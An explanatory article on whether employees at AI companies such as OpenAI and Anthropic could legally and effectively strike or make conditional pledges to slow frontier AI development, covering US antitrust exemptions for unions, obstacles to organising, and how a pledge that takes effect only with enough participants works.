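Employees have more freedom to coordinate, because laws from 1914 and 1932 exempt much union activity from antitrust rules. In 1941, the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies when a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. The exemption would probably cover workers at OpenAI and Anthropic if they coordinated strikes over plans to automate their own jobs.

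The exemption is much less secure if executives take part. In 1945, the Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had worked with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out competitors' goods. In 1965, it held that a union can lose the exemption by agreeing with one group of employers to impose terms on others. If Altman privately encouraged the two unions because he wanted both companies to slow down, a court could treat the unions as go-betweens for an illegal deal.

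Alexander acknowledges that his looped transformer example may be close to the legal limit. He says its legality could depend on whether the executives had a "nod-and-wink deal" and whether the demand was plausibly connected to working conditions. An agreement about a model's design has a much weaker connection to working conditions than one about pay or redundancies.

He expects any penalties to be weak and any lawsuit to outlast the time left before artificial general intelligence. That is a risky assumption, because a plaintiff who wins a private antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and the government can prosecute serious violations as crimes. Congress could remove the uncertainty by exempting agreements on AI safety, and executives could then make the deal themselves.

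### Would a strike work?

Staff disagree widely about the danger. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, while some of his colleagues think the current problems are fixable. Roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign "Pacing the Frontier", and many of them would presumably be even less willing to strike.

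Organisers could start with a smaller group and demands that colleagues share whether or not they worry about safety. Alexander suggests job security, but a union that people joined to protect their jobs might accept generous severance pay and let the company automate research anyway. Asking the company to keep its promises on outside evaluators would attract fewer people but serve safety more directly.

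Money is another obstacle to organising. Andrias reports that 1.3 per cent of workers in US professional and technical services belong to a union, compared with 6 per cent across the private sector. Technology workers are well paid and often identify with their employer's mission. At Anthropic, now a listed company, a strike could also reduce the value of employees' shares within hours.

But well-paid people can afford to go without a salary for longer than most strikers. Andrias also argues that employees who chose their work to benefit society may feel betrayed when their company acts against that aim. A Meta employee told Bansal that colleagues accepted the risk of layoffs in return for high pay until the company began monitoring them and moving them into new teams.

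Even a well-supported strike might only help competitors. If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work, Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could catch up, and Alexander admits that either could still build the looped transformer. He hopes that an agreement between two unions could give other companies a standard to follow and governments a starting point. A strike that won permanent access for evaluators would achieve more than one that delayed a model by a month.

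Researchers may not have this bargaining power for long. Alexander thinks AI could start to make them obsolete as soon as 2027, so he wants them to act quickly. Mills reports that unreleased models have advanced rapidly in AI research, among other fields. A company could use these models to continue some of the work during a strike, with fewer people checking the output. Safety staff who monitor running models might therefore have to stay at work while others strike, as emergency staff do in hospitals.

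### A pledge that takes effect only if enough people join

Someone who stops work alone could lose their job and achieve nothing. A conditional pledge reduces this risk, because people promise to act only if a certain number of colleagues do the same. For example, a researcher could promise to strike to demand access for outside evaluators if at least 60 of the 100 people who train her company's models also strike. Until 60 have pledged, nobody has to do anything and nobody outside needs to know who has pledged.

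The earlier example of ten employees shows how much this can help. Each was waiting for a certain number of others to sign (0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9), and open signing stopped after three people. Suppose instead that each tells a lawyer their number in confidence, and the lawyer looks for the largest group in which everybody's condition is met. That group is all ten, because if they act at once, each has nine colleagues acting with them, which is enough for even the most cautious.

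| Who is willing to take part | Result of open signing | Result of conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3 | 10 |
| All except the two who need 8 and 9 others | 3 | 8 |
| All except the two who each need 4 others | 3 | 3 |

The pledge is fragile, though. The other eight can still act if the two most cautious people refuse to take part, but if the two who need four others refuse, the group shrinks to three because too few colleagues remain to meet anyone else's condition. Organisers should therefore focus on persuading people who are moderately willing rather than the most committed.

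Employees could also break their pledge to strike, and no court would order them to keep it. Organisers could allow for this by waiting for more pledges than they need. They would also need someone employees trust to keep the names secret, most likely an outside lawyer.

The condition that triggers employees' pledges has to be easy to check. Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that companies find it hard to act on conditional promises because they would have to rely on ambiguous evidence about what others will do. A lawyer can count employees' pledges, but employees may still disagree about whether a new model is "too dangerous". They could more easily agree on whether outside evaluators had received their promised access by 1 March.

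Irving would rather see a company pause first and resume training if nobody follows. Employees could copy this by striking for one week and going back to work unless staff at a rival company joined them. They could not safely repeat this every month, because the Labor Board does not protect repeated short strikes that form part of one plan.
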